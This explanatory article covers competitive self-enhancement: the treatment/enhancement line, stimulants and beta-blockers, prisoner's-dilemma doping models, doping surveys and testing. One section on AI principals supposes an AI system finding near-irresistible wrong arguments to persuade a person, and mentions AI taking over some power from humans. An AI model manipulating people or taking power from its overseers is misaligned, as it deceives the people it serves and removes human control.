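# Competitive Pressure on Leaders and Professionals to Enhance or Harden Themselves

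## What self-enhancement under rivalry means

Self-enhancement under rivalry means changing one's own body or mind to keep up with competitors or get ahead of them. Athletes take stimulants to outlast other athletes, students take them before exams, and some musicians take a heart drug to keep their hands steady at auditions. These people are healthy, and they take the drugs partly because of what others are doing or what they think others are doing.

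The same pressure could in principle push people to change their character. Suppose a chief executive finds a way to feel less hesitation before closing a plant or staking the firm on a single product, and this helps her firm compete. Would her rivals have to do the same? The question also applies to generals and heads of government, and it is more pressing now that leaders can use powerful AI systems to carry out their decisions. The answer depends a good deal on what the person changes and who decides to make the change.

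### Treatment and enhancement

Enhancement means using a drug, device or other intervention to improve a healthy person's performance rather than to treat an illness. Ethicists mostly use the word in a similar way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Human Enhancement* (2015, revised 2025) reserves it for biomedical interventions that improve human form or functioning beyond what a person needs to restore or sustain health. The same intervention can be treatment or enhancement, depending on its use. An operation to strengthen a cyclist's ankle is treatment if the ankle is injured, but enhancement if the ankle is sound and the aim is a faster time. A regulator therefore cannot simply ban "enhancement drugs" as a class, because nearly all of them are also medicines that some patients need.

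The line between treatment and enhancement is hard to draw in practice. Sahakian, Bruhl and colleagues (2015), in *The impact of neuroscience on society*, ask whether it is restoration or enhancement when a healthy traveller takes a drug against jet lag, or when an elderly person who still works wants to perform as they did in their twenties. One common proposal ties treatment to a diagnosable disease, so that growth hormone is treatment for a patient whose body makes too little of it and enhancement for a patient with normal levels. This works tolerably well, but coining a new disease can turn an enhancement into a treatment, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that new diseases are not hard to coin.

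A current example is the US military's plan to start screening service members for low testosterone, which *Who really needs testosterone?* (Stone, 2026) reported in August. Restoring the hormone in a soldier with a real deficiency is medical treatment. But if the threshold for deficiency is set high enough, a screening programme for illness becomes a way of raising testosterone in healthy soldiers.

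### What people try to change

Most enhancement in use today aims to improve stamina and attention. Some targets emotion, mainly fear and anxiety, though a person might also want less empathy. Enhancement could also target dispositions, the settled ways in which someone makes decisions, such as risk aversion. A risk-averse person prefers a sure $50 to a coin toss for $100 or nothing, although the two are worth the same on average. Emotional self-enhancement means changing one's own feelings or dispositions to perform better, as the executive in the example above has done.

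In *The Harms of Enhancement and the Conclusive Reasons View*, Douglas (2015) imagines a ruthless businessman who uses a biomedical intervention to suppress his feelings of altruism because they get in the way of efficiency. He also imagines soldiers whose enhanced forgetfulness lets them commit atrocities repeatedly without the trauma that would otherwise follow. Douglas argues that empathy and sympathy hold people back from harming others, so an intervention that weakens them puts third parties at risk, even if the user chose it freely. These thought experiments show only that such an enhancement would be dangerous if it existed and people wanted it.

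The targets are also less separate in the brain than on paper. Psychologists distinguish "cold" cognition, such as memory and planning, from "hot" cognition, which involves emotion and motivation. Sahakian and colleagues report that modafinil, a drug people take to stay awake, affects both: it also improves the recognition of emotions and the motivation to carry out a task. Somebody who wants only to get through a night shift may therefore change a little in how they feel. (Reading other people's emotions better is, if anything, the opposite of hardening.)

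More of a trait is not always better. *Limits to human enhancement* cites the scholar Michael Bess's warning that people tend to confuse augmentation, a matter of quantity, with improvement, a matter of value. Faster reflexes might help a fighter pilot but cause an airline pilot to make errors. The same surely holds for fearlessness. A trader with no fear lacks a warning signal, and whether he profits from that depends on the market.

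### Five kinds of drug

Most of the evidence on enhancement under rivalry concerns five kinds of drug, three of them stimulants. Nerve cells signal to one another by releasing chemical messengers, such as dopamine and noradrenaline, which they then pump back in for reuse. Amphetamine makes the cells release more of these messengers and also interferes with the pumps. Methylphenidate (Ritalin) mainly blocks the pumps, so the messengers linger. Doctors prescribe both drugs for attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) and for narcolepsy, an illness that makes people fall asleep during the day. *Central nervous system stimulants in recreational and medical use* (Dodd, Ospina-Pinillos and Markowitz, 2025) lists alertness, energy, improved mood, a faster pulse and higher blood pressure among the typical effects of stimulants.

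Modafinil has a different chemical structure and carries a lower risk of addiction. Doctors prescribe it for narcolepsy and for sleepiness caused by shift work or sleep apnoea, a disorder of breathing during sleep. Nobody has fully explained how it works. It binds weakly to the dopamine pump, and *Modafinil for Promoting Wakefulness in Critically Ill Patients* cites an experiment in which the drug failed to keep mice awake if they lacked that pump.

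Beta-blockers, unlike stimulants, calm the body. Under stress, adrenaline and noradrenaline attach to beta receptors in the heart and make it beat faster. Beta-blockers prevent this by occupying the receptors. *Beta Blockers* (2026), an entry in the medical reference work StatPearls, lists high blood pressure, irregular heartbeat, tremor and migraine prevention among their approved uses. Performance anxiety is not an approved use, but the entry notes that doctors prescribe one beta-blocker, propranolol, to people whose hearts race and who sweat and flush in front of an audience.

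Testosterone is a hormone that men produce in much larger amounts than women. It attaches to receptors inside cells and changes which genes are active, which helps build muscle. It also affects sex drive and mood. Doctors prescribe it to men whose bodies make too little. AP's *Trump officials want to make testosterone drugs easier to prescribe* (2026) describes a long dispute over the benefits and risks of this treatment.

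### Choice, imposition and selection

Competition can spread a trait through choice, imposition, or selection. Choice, the most familiar route, means that people adopt the trait themselves. For example, a student who would rather sleep takes a friend's methylphenidate the night before an exam because she believes that half the class is doing it. Imposition means that a superior requires the change, as when a sales manager sends the whole team on a compulsory course in not taking no for an answer. Selection favors people who already have the trait, so nobody has to decide to change or be ordered to. For example, a debt-collection agency promotes the man who brings in the most money, and he was already untroubled by debtors' stories when he arrived.

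Douglas shows how voluntary enhancement can lead to compulsory enhancement. When some people enhance themselves, others may have to follow just to keep their standard of living, and he allows that one might call this soft coercion. Widespread use may then weaken objections to enhancement, and a government that sees the gain in productivity may make it compulsory. His precedent is primary school, which states made compulsory partly because they believed it made people more productive.

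All three routes can occur in one institution. Soldiers live in a culture that prizes strength and sacrifice, so many would accept an enhancement unprompted. A Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry points out that those who refuse may risk their careers or operational status. That risk brings choice close to imposition. The same entry discusses genetic screening of recruits, which would be selection, because the army would change its soldiers by changing whom it admits.

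The distinction matters because an organisation can become more ruthless without anyone in it changing. Suppose that one junior manager in ten is ruthless, and that at each level a ruthless manager is three times as likely as any other to be promoted. Ruthless managers would then make up a quarter of those promoted once, half of those promoted twice and three quarters of those promoted three times. Real firms may reward ruthlessness far less than this, and some may punish it, but any steady bias in its favour would compound over several levels of promotion.

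So a hard-hearted board of directors is poor evidence that its members hardened themselves. The remedies also differ. Drug tests can deter people from choosing a drug, and a legal right to refuse can protect them from an employer who demands one. Neither remedy affects who gets selected; that requires changing the criteria for promotion.

How strongly rivals influence one another's choices depends on the kind of gain they seek. A positional benefit comes from being ahead of others, so it disappears when everyone makes the same change. Cass (2023), in *Positional Goods and Social Equality*, gives the example of a bachelor's degree, which helps a job-seeker more when fewer of the other applicants have one. Cass distinguishes two kinds of positional good. The value of a degree on the job market is only "position-sensitive", because an economy can create more good jobs, or employers can stop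 rewarding surplus qualifications. First place in a race is "position-defined", because it consists in ranking above everyone else, and growth cannot create more first places.

This distinction separates cases of enhancement that look alike. A surgeon who takes a drug to stay alert at four in the morning helps the patient, whatever other surgeons do. A candidate who takes the same drug to win the only vacant post gains only what another candidate loses. If every candidate takes it, they all bear the side effects and their ranking stays roughly the same. An executive's nerve seems to have both kinds of effect, since some bold investments create wealth that a timid firm would not have created, while others only take customers from a competitor.

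### The person whom an AI system serves

An AI system's principal is the person whose instructions and values it serves, such as an executive, an official or a commander. The term comes from law and economics, where an agent acts on a principal's behalf. Much work on AI safety is meant to make systems faithful to their principals, because a capable system that pursued some other goal could do enormous damage.

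But a faithful system also transmits the principal's faults. If a commander has kept himself awake for three days on amphetamine, or has found a drug that mutes his horror at casualties, a perfectly obedient system carries out what he wants now, even if he would have rejected it a week earlier. A human staff officer might at least stall, or ask for the order in writing. *AI things that are perhaps as important as human-controlled AI*, an essay on priorities in AI safety, similarly argues that even if people keep control of AI, a great deal still depends on their wisdom, by which it means moral reflection and philosophical caution more than skill at forecasting.

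Wei Dai, a writer on AI safety, calls the general worry "human safety problems". He argues that many of the safety problems of AI systems are likely to have counterparts in humans, so designers should not assume that the humans are safe. LessWrong's *Human-AI Safety*, a list of forum posts, includes posts by him on the subject from as early as December 2018.

The comparison rests on two weaknesses of machine-learning systems. First, these systems often behave sensibly on the kind of data they learned from and badly on anything else. Human values may fail in the same way, since they formed under ordinary conditions that no longer hold for a person who suddenly gains vast power or the means to edit their own emotions. Second, machine-learning systems can be manipulated. Someone who knows how an image classifier works can make it mislabel a picture by altering the picture very slightly. An AI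 system that searches for whatever persuades a particular person might likewise find an argument that is wrong and almost irresistible. *Human safety problem*, a page of notes on the idea, quotes a blunter description of the human as "a really badly designed AI" that has passed its tests only on a very narrow range of inputs.

People may be less vulnerable to this than an image classifier, because they can reason explicitly and sometimes notice that a situation is strange and that their gut reaction may be worthless in it. Human reasoning has also coped with environments very different from the one it evolved in. But cults and conspiracy theories suggest that this safeguard fails fairly often, even when only other humans are doing the persuading. The size of the problem is still an open question, and Wei Dai himself has asked for empirical evidence on it. He also thinks AI might help, either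 by supporting people's moral reflection or by taking over some power from humans who are probably unsafe.

Rivalry makes the problem worse by turning moral doubt into a handicap, much as hesitation was for the executive's competitors. A leader with simple, fixed values can tell an AI system to block every message that might change those values, while one who is unsure about right and wrong and wants to keep learning has to keep listening, and so stays exposed to rivals who would like to manipulate them. A leader could therefore be tempted to get rid of moral doubt even without taking a drug.

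## Why rivals enhance even when all would be better off abstaining

Someone who takes a drug to keep up with rivals may, without contradiction, sincerely wish that nobody took it. Game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, has a simple model in which two sensible people each do what is best for themselves and both end up worse off than if both had chosen differently.

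### The two-player game

Suppose two equally good runners compete for a prize worth W. If both are clean, each wins half the time and can expect W/2. A drug raises a runner's chance of winning by g if the other runner has not taken it, but the user loses c, which covers side effects, money and a bad conscience. If both take it, the advantages cancel and each again wins half the time. Each runner decides in secret before the race whether to take the drug.

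If a runner's rival is clean, taking the drug raises the runner's chance of winning from 1/2 to 1/2 + g. If the rival has taken it, the runner's chance is 1/2 − g without the drug and 1/2 with it. Either way, the drug adds g to her chance of winning, which is worth gW to her, but she loses c by taking it. So if gW is greater than c, she does better by taking the drug whatever her rival does. Her rival is in the same position, so both take it, and each can expect W/2 − c instead of the W/2 they could have expected if both had abstained.

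With a prize of 100, a gain of 0.2 in the chance of winning and a cost of 5, the expected results are:

| | Her rival stays clean | Her rival enhances |
|---|---|---|
| She stays clean | 50 each | 30 for her, 65 for her rival |
| She enhances | 65 for her, 30 for her rival | 45 each |

In both columns she gains 15 by moving from the upper row to the lower one. But when both runners do this, each drops from 50 to 45. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, after a story in which two suspects in separate cells both confess, although both would get lighter sentences if neither did. An enhancement race is the same dilemma with any number of rivals.

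Both runners will take even a more harmful drug as long as its cost stays below gW, which is 20 here. At a cost of 19, both still take it and each ends up with 31. The runners therefore end up worst off when the drug is almost too harmful to be worth taking. A penalty too weak to deter them also adds to the cost, which is why *The Performance-Enhancing Drug Game* (Haugen, 2004) warns that ineffective anti-doping work can leave athletes worse off than none.

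### Unequal rivals and larger fields

Gunnar Breivik described doping as a prisoner's dilemma in 1987. *The doping dilemma is not the only dilemma in sport* (Haugen, 2023) credits him as the first to do so and presents Haugen's 2004 game as a mathematical version of Breivik's idea. In that game, the drug guarantees victory over a clean opponent, so g is 1/2, and both athletes dope whenever the prize is more than twice the expected cost.

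Competitors with no hope of winning also face this pressure. Brown (2008), in *The Doping Game*, a worked example for *Scientific American*, assumes that a professional cyclist who stays clean has a 50 per cent chance of being too slow to keep his place on the team, which would cost him $1 million. With Brown's other figures, which are only illustrative, two clean riders can expect $1 million each and two doped riders $0.8 million each. A clean rider racing against a doped one can expect to lose $0.4 million, so he dopes to keep his job.

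Real rivals are seldom equal. *The Economics of Doping* (Berentsen, 2002) models a contest between a favourite and an underdog, and assumes that the drug adds more to the underdog's chance of winning because the favourite has less room to improve. If the drug is cheap enough for both to gain from it, both take it, as before. If it costs too much for the favourite's small gain but not for the underdog's larger one, the favourite wants to dope only if the underdog does, to cancel the underdog's advantage. The underdog wants to dope only if the favourite does not, since against a doped favourite the drug only restores his original poor odds. Each could exploit a predictable choice by the other, so each dopes some of the time.

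Suppose the favourite wins 80 per cent of races when both athletes are clean, the drug guarantees victory over a clean opponent, the prize is 100 and the drug costs 45. By Berentsen's formulas, the favourite dopes about 58 per cent of the time and the underdog about 42 per cent. The favourite's chance of winning falls from 80 to about 73 per cent, even though he dopes more often. After subtracting the cost of the drug, his expected payoff drops from 80 to about 47 and the underdog's from 20 to about 8. Berentsen shows that neither athlete is better off in any equilibrium of the game (an outcome in which neither can gain by changing only his own choice) than if the drug did not exist. He suggests that similar effects may occur in contests for promotion. If so, both the people who are ahead and those who are behind may enhance themselves.

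With more than two athletes, the way prizes are divided affects who dopes. Haugen, Nepusz and Petróczi (2013), in *The Multi-Player Performance-Enhancing Drug Game*, assume equally good athletes and a drug that always beats a clean rival. If the prizes fall in equal steps from first place to last, either everyone dopes or no one does. The drug improves an athlete's average finish by the same number of places however many others have taken it. In a field of ten, the improvement is four and a half places. Since each place gained is worth the same amount, whether the drug is worth taking doesn't depend on how many others dope.

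Most sports pay far more at the top, which leads some athletes to dope and others to stay clean. Suppose ten athletes compete for a single prize of 100, and a drug costs 15. If six dope, each has a one-in-six chance of the prize, worth about 16.7, which just covers the cost. A seventh would reduce each doper's expected winnings to about 14.3, less than the drug costs, so the other four stay clean and win nothing. If all ten had abstained, each could have expected 10. Instead, the six who doped can expect to clear less than 2 each, so everyone is worse off. Haugen and colleagues also find that mixed or unpredictable outcomes occur under a wider range of conditions as the field grows, and they caution against basing policy on two-player models.

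### Helmets, houses and working hours

The same structure appears where no drugs are involved. *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* (Schelling, 1973) begins with a *Newsweek* report on why professional ice hockey players played without helmets, even after Teddy Green of the Boston Bruins suffered a brain injury from a stick. One player told the magazine that it was foolish not to wear a helmet, but he didn't because the others didn't, and that nobody would mind if the league made them all wear one. Another, Don Awrey, was so shaken that he promised to start wearing a helmet whatever anybody said, but Schelling notes that television viewers in Boston could see he still wasn't wearing one.

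Schelling then asks how many people must restrain themselves before they are better off, even if no one else does. For some problems, the number is well below the whole group. A few shipowners can share the cost of a lighthouse and still benefit, even though others use it for free. In a contest for a single prize, the number is much higher. If nine of the ten athletes above agree to stay clean, the tenth takes the drug and wins, which leaves the nine worse off than if they had made no pact.

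Cornell economist Robert Frank wrote in the Taipei Times (2005) that hockey players left to themselves skate without helmets, yet almost always vote for a helmet rule in secret ballots. He attributes this to hockey rewarding relative performance. A player without a helmet may see and hear a little better, but this helps his team only until the other team does the same. Frank finds the same pattern in offices, where staying late improves one person's chance of promotion. Once everyone stays late, the chances are roughly what they were before, and they all work until eight in the evening just to avoid falling behind.

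Competition over rank leads to waste only when people care more about rank in some things than in others. In *Positional Externalities Cause Large and Preventable Welfare Losses*, Frank (2005) asks readers to choose between a 4,000-square-foot house where others have 6,000, and a 3,000-square-foot house where others have 2,000. Most people say they would take the smaller house. But when the choice is between four weeks of holiday where others have six, and two weeks where others have one, most take the four weeks. People care more about their rank in housing than in leisure, so they give up too much leisure to buy houses. If they cared equally about rank in both, there would be no arms race, because getting ahead in one would mean falling behind in the other. An athlete who enhances seems to make a similarly lopsided trade, giving up health, which is worth having however healthy his rivals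 are, for a place in the ranking.

### Would the rivals vote for a ban?

If the game describes athletes correctly, they should want a doping ban that applies to everyone. In *Why Athletic Doping Should Be Banned*, Chwang ranks the possible rules by how much an athlete would prefer them, shown here with their payoffs from the table above. An athlete would most like to be the only one allowed to dope (65), followed by a ban for everyone (50), permission for everyone (45), and being the only one who must abstain (30). No league can make every athlete the only one allowed to dope, so the best policy it can offer all of them is a ban. Chwang concludes that such a ban is not objectionably paternalistic, because it gives athletes something they want and cannot get by acting alone.

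One objection is that some athletes respond to a drug better than others and would prefer that it be allowed. Chwang answers that an athlete seldom has good reason to think he is one of them. And any athlete who would win a prize only if doping were allowed would take it from someone who would have won it under a ban. Since the number of prizes doesn't change, the harm to health is a reason to prefer the ban.

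Chwang accepts that his argument gives no reason to ban a drug that is truly safe and cheap, but he thinks few drugs stay safe under competition. Small doses of EPO, a hormone that raises the number of red blood cells, pose little danger to athletes. But larger doses keep improving performance well past the point where they become dangerous, so rivals would keep raising the dose. The two-player game leaves out this escalation because each player chooses only whether to take the drug, not how much.

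Frank gives no figures for the hockey players' secret ballots, but some are available from baseball. The Associated Press' *Steroid issue clouds All-Star game* (2002), published when Major League Baseball had no random drug testing, reported a *USA Today* survey of 750 players, 556 of whom answered at least one question. About 79 per cent said they would agree to independent testing, 44 per cent said they felt pressure to take steroids, and only 17 per cent backed their union's resistance to testing. This fits Chwang's argument fairly well, but many of those who favoured testing may have been clean players who wanted protection, so the survey doesn't show that users themselves would have preferred a ban.

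Only 55 of 708 skaters in the National Hockey League wore neck guards in the 2024–25 season, according to Bleacher Report. Under an agreement between the NHL and its players' union, players who debut in 2026–27 or later must wear neck protection, while those with earlier experience may still choose. This exemption is a little awkward for the theory, because established players who went without guards only because their rivals did should have wanted the rule to cover them too. Perhaps many find the guards uncomfortable.

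Chwang's solution also assumes a league that can enforce a ban. He calls doping a trivial problem compared with pollution because it is clear who governs a sport. Two firms in different countries, or two hostile governments, may have no authority above them that could impose a ban on both.

### When the race does not start

Rivals take a drug only if it helps enough to justify its cost. If it raises the chance of winning by only 0.02, it is worth 2 to each runner in the example but costs 5, so neither takes it. They would also abstain if the private cost were above 20. Haugen argues that abstaining is normal outside sport, because an investment that decides the contest starts a race only if the prize is more than twice the cost, and ordinary competitive markets rarely offer returns of over 100 per cent. He expects the dilemma mainly where a few people earn very much and most earn almost nothing,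 as in top-level sport, music or film. This is reassuring about firms but less so about the people who run them, because a company with thin profit margins can still have a contest for chief executive with one winner and an enormous prize.

Benefits that are not positional also change the result. Suppose the drug gives each user a further benefit worth 8 that is unrelated to beating anyone, such as a safer drive home. Two enhanced rivals then get 53 each, and neither has reason to regret that both took it. If the benefit goes to other people, as with the surgeon operating at four in the morning, the surgeons may still lose by competing while their patients gain. Haugen makes the same point with oil producers, who would all earn more if they restricted output together. When they fail to do so, they earn less and everyone else gets cheap petrol. Chwang thinks musicians fall in between, because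 audiences care how well a concert is played as well as who won the audition.

Rivals who meet repeatedly can sometimes restrain each other. Suppose each runner stays clean as long as the other does, and dopes in every later race once the other has doped. A runner who cheats then gains 15 in the first race and loses 5 in each one after that. Cheating brings no net gain on average if, after every race, there is at least a 75 per cent chance of another. But this restraint works only if each runner can see what the other is doing. Schelling observes that people adjust easily to choices that are visible and repeated, and that they often make once-for-all choices without knowing what others are choosing. Doping is harder to see than a helmet, so a runner who loses to a doped rival may think she just had a bad day.

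In some rivalries, the best reply to a reckless opponent is to give way rather than copy him.

### False beliefs

The runners choose based on the advantage they expect from the drug, which may differ from the one it gives. Suppose the drug does nothing, but both runners believe it adds 0.2 to the chance of winning. They both take it, split the races evenly and end up with 45 each. Two equally good runners would get the same results if the drug worked, so these runners have no reason to doubt it. One of them could test the drug by stopping, but she believes this would cut her expected payoff from 45 to 30, and she would need many races to tell a useless drug from chance.

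Some hockey players may have been mistaken about the advantage of playing without a helmet. According to the report that Schelling quotes, many believed a helmet would put them at a disadvantage. He does not say whether they were right, but the answer affects the remedy. Farnam Street, a website that discusses Frank's later book *The Darwin Economy*, presents the argument that a locker-room sign about head injuries would not solve the players' problem, because they need a mandate. That is true if playing without a helmet really helps. If it does not, a sign with good evidence of that might be enough.

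People can also be wrong about what their rivals are doing. In the basic game this changes nothing, since doping is the better choice whether or not the rival dopes. Beliefs about rivals do affect the choice once athletes care about fair play. *The Performance-Enhancing Drug Game Reconsidered* (Eber, 2008) adds this concern to Haugen's model. Suppose a runner who dopes against a clean rival feels bad enough to take 20 off her payoff. Doping alone is now worth 45 instead of 65, so she would rather stay clean and get 50. Against a doped rival she would still rather dope. Both clean and both doped are now stable outcomes, and the runners must trust each other to reach the better one. With these numbers, she dopes if she thinks her rival is more than 25 per cent likely to dope.

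A rumour that rivals are enhancing could lead people to enhance when all of them would otherwise have abstained. In *The Doping Dilemma*, an article on professional cycling, Shermer writes that merely thinking everyone else dopes makes the temptation psychologically overwhelming. Baseball players in 2002 had little reliable information about how many others used steroids. The former star Jose Canseco put the figure at 85 per cent of players, the Associated Press reported, while the pitcher Tom Glavine said he would bet virtually everything he had that it was lower.

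### Training has the same structure

The fact that enhancement traps people in a race does not by itself show that it is wrong, because widely accepted practices can create the same race. Haugen's 2023 paper replaces the drug with ordinary training, which is also a burden to the athlete and also helps her beat a rival who does without it. If the prize is worth more than twice the burden of training, both athletes train, and each has the same chance of winning as if neither had. The mathematics is the same as for the drug, and Haugen says this is also true of hiring a better coach, improving one's diet and developing faster shoes. Some of these practices are admirable, and hardly anybody wants to ban them.

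Chwang accepts that training is an arms race but defends treating it differently from drug use. Athletes enjoy some of their training, and spectators would lose interest in players who never practised. Limits on training are also hard to police, whereas a laboratory that already tests for a large dose of a drug can test for any dose at little extra cost. He also weighs the size of the harm. Carbon-fibre bicycle parts start an arms race too, but the money it costs cyclists is trivial compared with the damage from large doses of drugs. Where training does serious harm, the same reasoning supports limiting it. American football's professional league and its players' union have discussed cutting practice to reduce concussions, and college sport already restricts practice and games so that students have time to study.

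## How doping spread among athletes and what testing changed

Doping tests are a poor measure of how many athletes dope. Sagoe, Cruyff and colleagues report in *Doping Prevalence in Sport from Indirect Estimation Models* (2026) that about 1 per cent of tests come back positive each year, but a test can detect a drug only for a limited time after use. Researchers therefore also survey athletes, using methods that protect anyone who admits to doping. Their estimates are many times higher than 1 per cent, though they disagree about how much higher.

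### How many athletes dope

*Doping in Two Elite Athletics Competitions Assessed by Randomized-Response Surveys* (Ulrich, Pope and colleagues, 2018) is the most cited survey of doping. It covered 2,167 athletes at two events in 2011, the World Championships in Athletics in Daegu, South Korea, and the Pan-Arab Games in Doha, Qatar. To keep answers private, the researchers used a randomised response technique. Each athlete thought of someone whose birthday they knew. If the birthday fell in the first ten days of a month, the athlete answered a harmless question, whether that person was born between January and June. Otherwise, the athlete answered whether they had knowingly used a prohibited substance or method in the past 12 months. Only the athlete knew which question their "yes" or "no" answered.

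The researchers could still estimate the total. About 33 per cent of athletes would get the harmless question and half of those would say yes, contributing 16.5 percentage points of the "yes" answers. The result for Daegu implies that about 45.7 per cent of all the athletes said yes. Subtracting 16.5 leaves 29.2, and dividing that by 0.67, the share who got the doping question, gives an estimate of 43.6 per cent. The estimate for Doha was 57.1 per cent. Testers at the same events found 2 positives among 440 athletes in Daegu (0.5 per cent) and 24 among 670 in Doha (3.6 per cent).

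Athletes had to tap "yes" to open the survey, and some answered so fast that they may have just kept tapping it. When Ulrich and colleagues left out the fastest 30 per cent, the estimates fell to about 30 per cent for Daegu and 45 per cent for Doha, which they treat as lower bounds. Dopers who lied would have lowered the estimates. Athletes who answered at random would have pulled them towards 50 per cent, but about 84 per cent of athletes would have had to answer that way to turn a true rate of 10 per cent into an estimate of 43.6 per cent.

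A different method gave much lower figures for the same events. In *Hidden figures*, Petróczi, Cruyff and colleagues (2022) describe a survey in which athletes saw five statements, four about birthdays and one admitting to doping, and reported only how many were true. They estimated that 21.2 per cent had doped in Daegu and 10.6 per cent in Doha. (Petróczi also co-wrote the 2018 paper.) Each birthday statement had an even chance of being true, so the average count should have been two if nobody doped, and higher if anybody did. It was slightly below two at both events, so the researchers had to assume that some athletes had not followed the instructions.

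The estimate depends heavily on what those athletes did instead. Petróczi and colleagues assumed that they picked a low number at random. Ulrich, Cléret and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing the Prevalence of Doping Among Elite Athletes*, replied that people adding up statements in their heads also forget some. On that assumption, the same answers imply that at least 37 per cent doped in Daegu and 40 per cent in Doha. They also pointed out that the counting method put the use of vitamins and other supplements in Doha at 8.6 per cent, while other research on elite athletes suggests about 70 per cent.

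The supplement figure is a serious problem for the low estimates, but it may not explain the whole gap. Petróczi and colleagues describe a British study in which both methods put the use of certain supplements at around 60 per cent, but one put doping at 12.8 per cent and the other at 55.4 per cent. Neither method looks precise enough to settle the matter. But even the lowest estimates are about three times the rate of positive tests in Doha and over forty times the rate in Daegu.

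Sagoe and colleagues pooled 34 studies that used such indirect methods, with about 46,000 participants. They estimate that 14.1 per cent of competitive athletes in studies covering several sports had doped in the past year, and 22.6 per cent at some point in their lives. Most of the studies come from Europe, and the participants range from schoolboys to international competitors, so the rate among world finalists could well be higher. Where researchers checked, an average of 29 per cent of participants had not followed the instructions. The 2011 surveys are also old, and Ulrich and colleagues say their reanalysis does not show how common doping is today.

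### How doping passes from one athlete to another

Professional cyclists have described how EPO, which boosts red blood cells, spread through their sport in the 1990s. Frankie Andreu, who rode in support of a team leader, told Shermer that he had managed this job for years until races became much faster around 1996. By 1999 he had concluded that too many other riders were using EPO for him to keep up without it. Much like the rider in Brown's example, he wanted to keep his job.

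Tyler Hamilton, a former team-mate of Lance Armstrong, describes a more gradual introduction in his memoir *The Secret Race* (2012). He noticed that favoured colleagues collected small white bags after races. Later a team doctor gave him a capsule of testosterone, presenting it as good for his health, and EPO followed. Hamilton thought that riders typically started doping about a thousand days into their professional careers. Riders who confess have an interest in saying that they had little choice, but these accounts show that, on top of the pressure from rivals, a team could give a newcomer a supplier, instructions and the example of people he respected, all of which made it easier to start doping.

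Cycling's early attempt to control EPO limited how much riders could take. Laboratories could not yet tell the injected hormone from the body's own, as Berentsen noted in 2002, so the International Cycling Union measured haematocrit, the share of the blood made up of red cells. A male rider with a haematocrit above 50 per cent had to stop racing for at least 15 days, officially for his health. Officials removed Marco Pantani from the 1999 Giro d'Italia under this rule while he was leading with one day left. The limit restrained the escalating doses that worry Chwang, but a rider with a natural level of 42 per cent could still take EPO until he reached 49.

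Jose Canseco, a star baseball hitter of the late 1980s and 1990s, wrote in his autobiography that he had improved his team-mates by introducing them to steroids. Gould and Kaplan (2008) tested this claim in *Learning Unethical Practices from a Co-worker* by tracking players' results over the years, and found that players improved significantly after playing with him. None of 30 comparable players of the same era had a similar effect on their team-mates. If Canseco had been no different from the others, he would have ranked first of the 31 by luck only about 3 per cent of the time. The published version (2011) adds that the effect disappeared after 2003, when baseball introduced drug testing.

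Gould and Kaplan had data on players' performance but no direct record of who took steroids. Canseco might have taught his team-mates to train harder or swing differently, although it is not obvious why testing would have ended the benefit of that. The fact that the benefit ended when testing began is weaker evidence of steroid use than it looks, because Canseco had left the major leagues by 2003 and his former team-mates were getting older. *Did Jose Canseco Really Improve the Performance of His Teammates*, a published critique, re-examines those players' results and disputes that they support the study's conclusion. The study is suggestive and fits Canseco's own account, but it cannot establish how many players he led to use steroids. Gould and Kaplan think the pattern may extend to other workplaces where competition rewards unethical methods.

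### Adding tests to the game

Testing changes the doping game by adding an expected penalty to the cost of the drug. In the example with a prize of 100, doping leaves a runner 15 better off whatever her rival does. Suppose she loses 200 if caught, counting any lost prize, the ban and the disgrace. If her chance of getting caught is q, her expected loss from testing is 200q. Abstaining is the better choice when 200q is more than 15, that is, when q is above 7.5 per cent. Her rival faces the same calculation, so both stay clean and each can expect 50 again instead of 45.

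Testers in Daegu seem to have fallen well short of a 7.5 per cent chance of catching a doper. If 21 per cent of the athletes they tested had doped in the past year, they caught about one doper in 47. On the higher estimate of 44 per cent, they caught one in 96. Whether testers in Doha reached 7.5 per cent depends on which survey is right, since they caught one doper in three on the low estimate and one in 16 on the high one. Athletes may face several tests a year, which raises their total risk of being caught.

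The threshold also rises with the prize. If the prize is 1,000 and nothing else changes, the drug adds 200 to the runner's expected winnings and still costs 5, so only a 97.5 per cent chance of detection would deter her. Officials could increase the penalty instead, but a ban means little to an athlete about to retire, and harsh penalties are hard on anyone who falsely tests positive.

Berentsen's model includes such errors. Whether testing deters a runner depends on how much doping adds to her risk of a positive test, so if 1 per cent of clean athletes also test positive, the tests must catch 8.5 per cent of dopers to deter doping. If 100 athletes in a field of 1,000 dope, these tests would catch eight or nine of them and wrongly accuse nine clean athletes. Officials can reduce false accusations by requiring a higher level of a substance for a positive test, but then more dopers escape.

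Some drugs also leave the body quickly. The Athletics Integrity Unit's *'Reckless' Kerley Banned for Two Years for Whereabouts Failures* (2026) states that testers may have only a few days, or even hours, to detect a sophisticated substance. Leading athletes must therefore name a 60-minute slot each day when testers can find them without warning. A tribunal banned the American sprinter Fred Kerley until August 2027 for three whereabouts failures within 12 months. The rule treats avoiding a test as an offence because an athlete who could disappear for a few days at the right time would be unlikely to test positive.

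The people who run a sport may not want to catch everyone, because a positive test can drive away sponsors and viewers, while undetected doping does them no harm in the short run. Ulrich and colleagues waited almost six years to publish their survey because they had to negotiate with the World Anti-Doping Agency and the international athletics federation over the right to release it. Partial results reached the *New York Times* in 2013, and a British parliamentary committee put a confidential draft online two years later. World Athletics has since handed the policing of doping to the Athletics Integrity Unit, which the federation created but which operates independently.

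### Other ways to deter doping

Whistleblowers can expose doping long after the drug has left the body. The US Anti-Doping Agency built its 2012 case against Armstrong largely on sworn testimony from former team-mates, and insiders also helped to expose Russia's state programme. If four people know about a runner's doping and each has a 2 per cent chance of reporting it, her total risk of being reported is about 7.8 per cent, which is enough to deter her in the example without any test. This gives dopers a reason to tell as few people as possible, which should also slow the spread of doping among team-mates. But the people who know most have often doped themselves, so they need some promise of leniency before they talk.

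Officials could also base the penalty on where the athlete finishes. Berentsen compares this with the Olympic rules of his time, which applied the same sanctions to winners and losers. He shows that uniform sanctions cannot always keep athletes clean and still make competing worthwhile, whereas sanctions based on rank can, and with fewer tests. A race between two runners in which officials can run only one test shows part of the advantage. If they choose a runner at random, they test a doper half the time, and the test must catch 15 per cent of dopers to deter doping. But a doper beats a clean rival 70 per cent of the time, so if officials always test the winner, a test that catches about 11 per cent is enough to stop either runner from being the first to dope.

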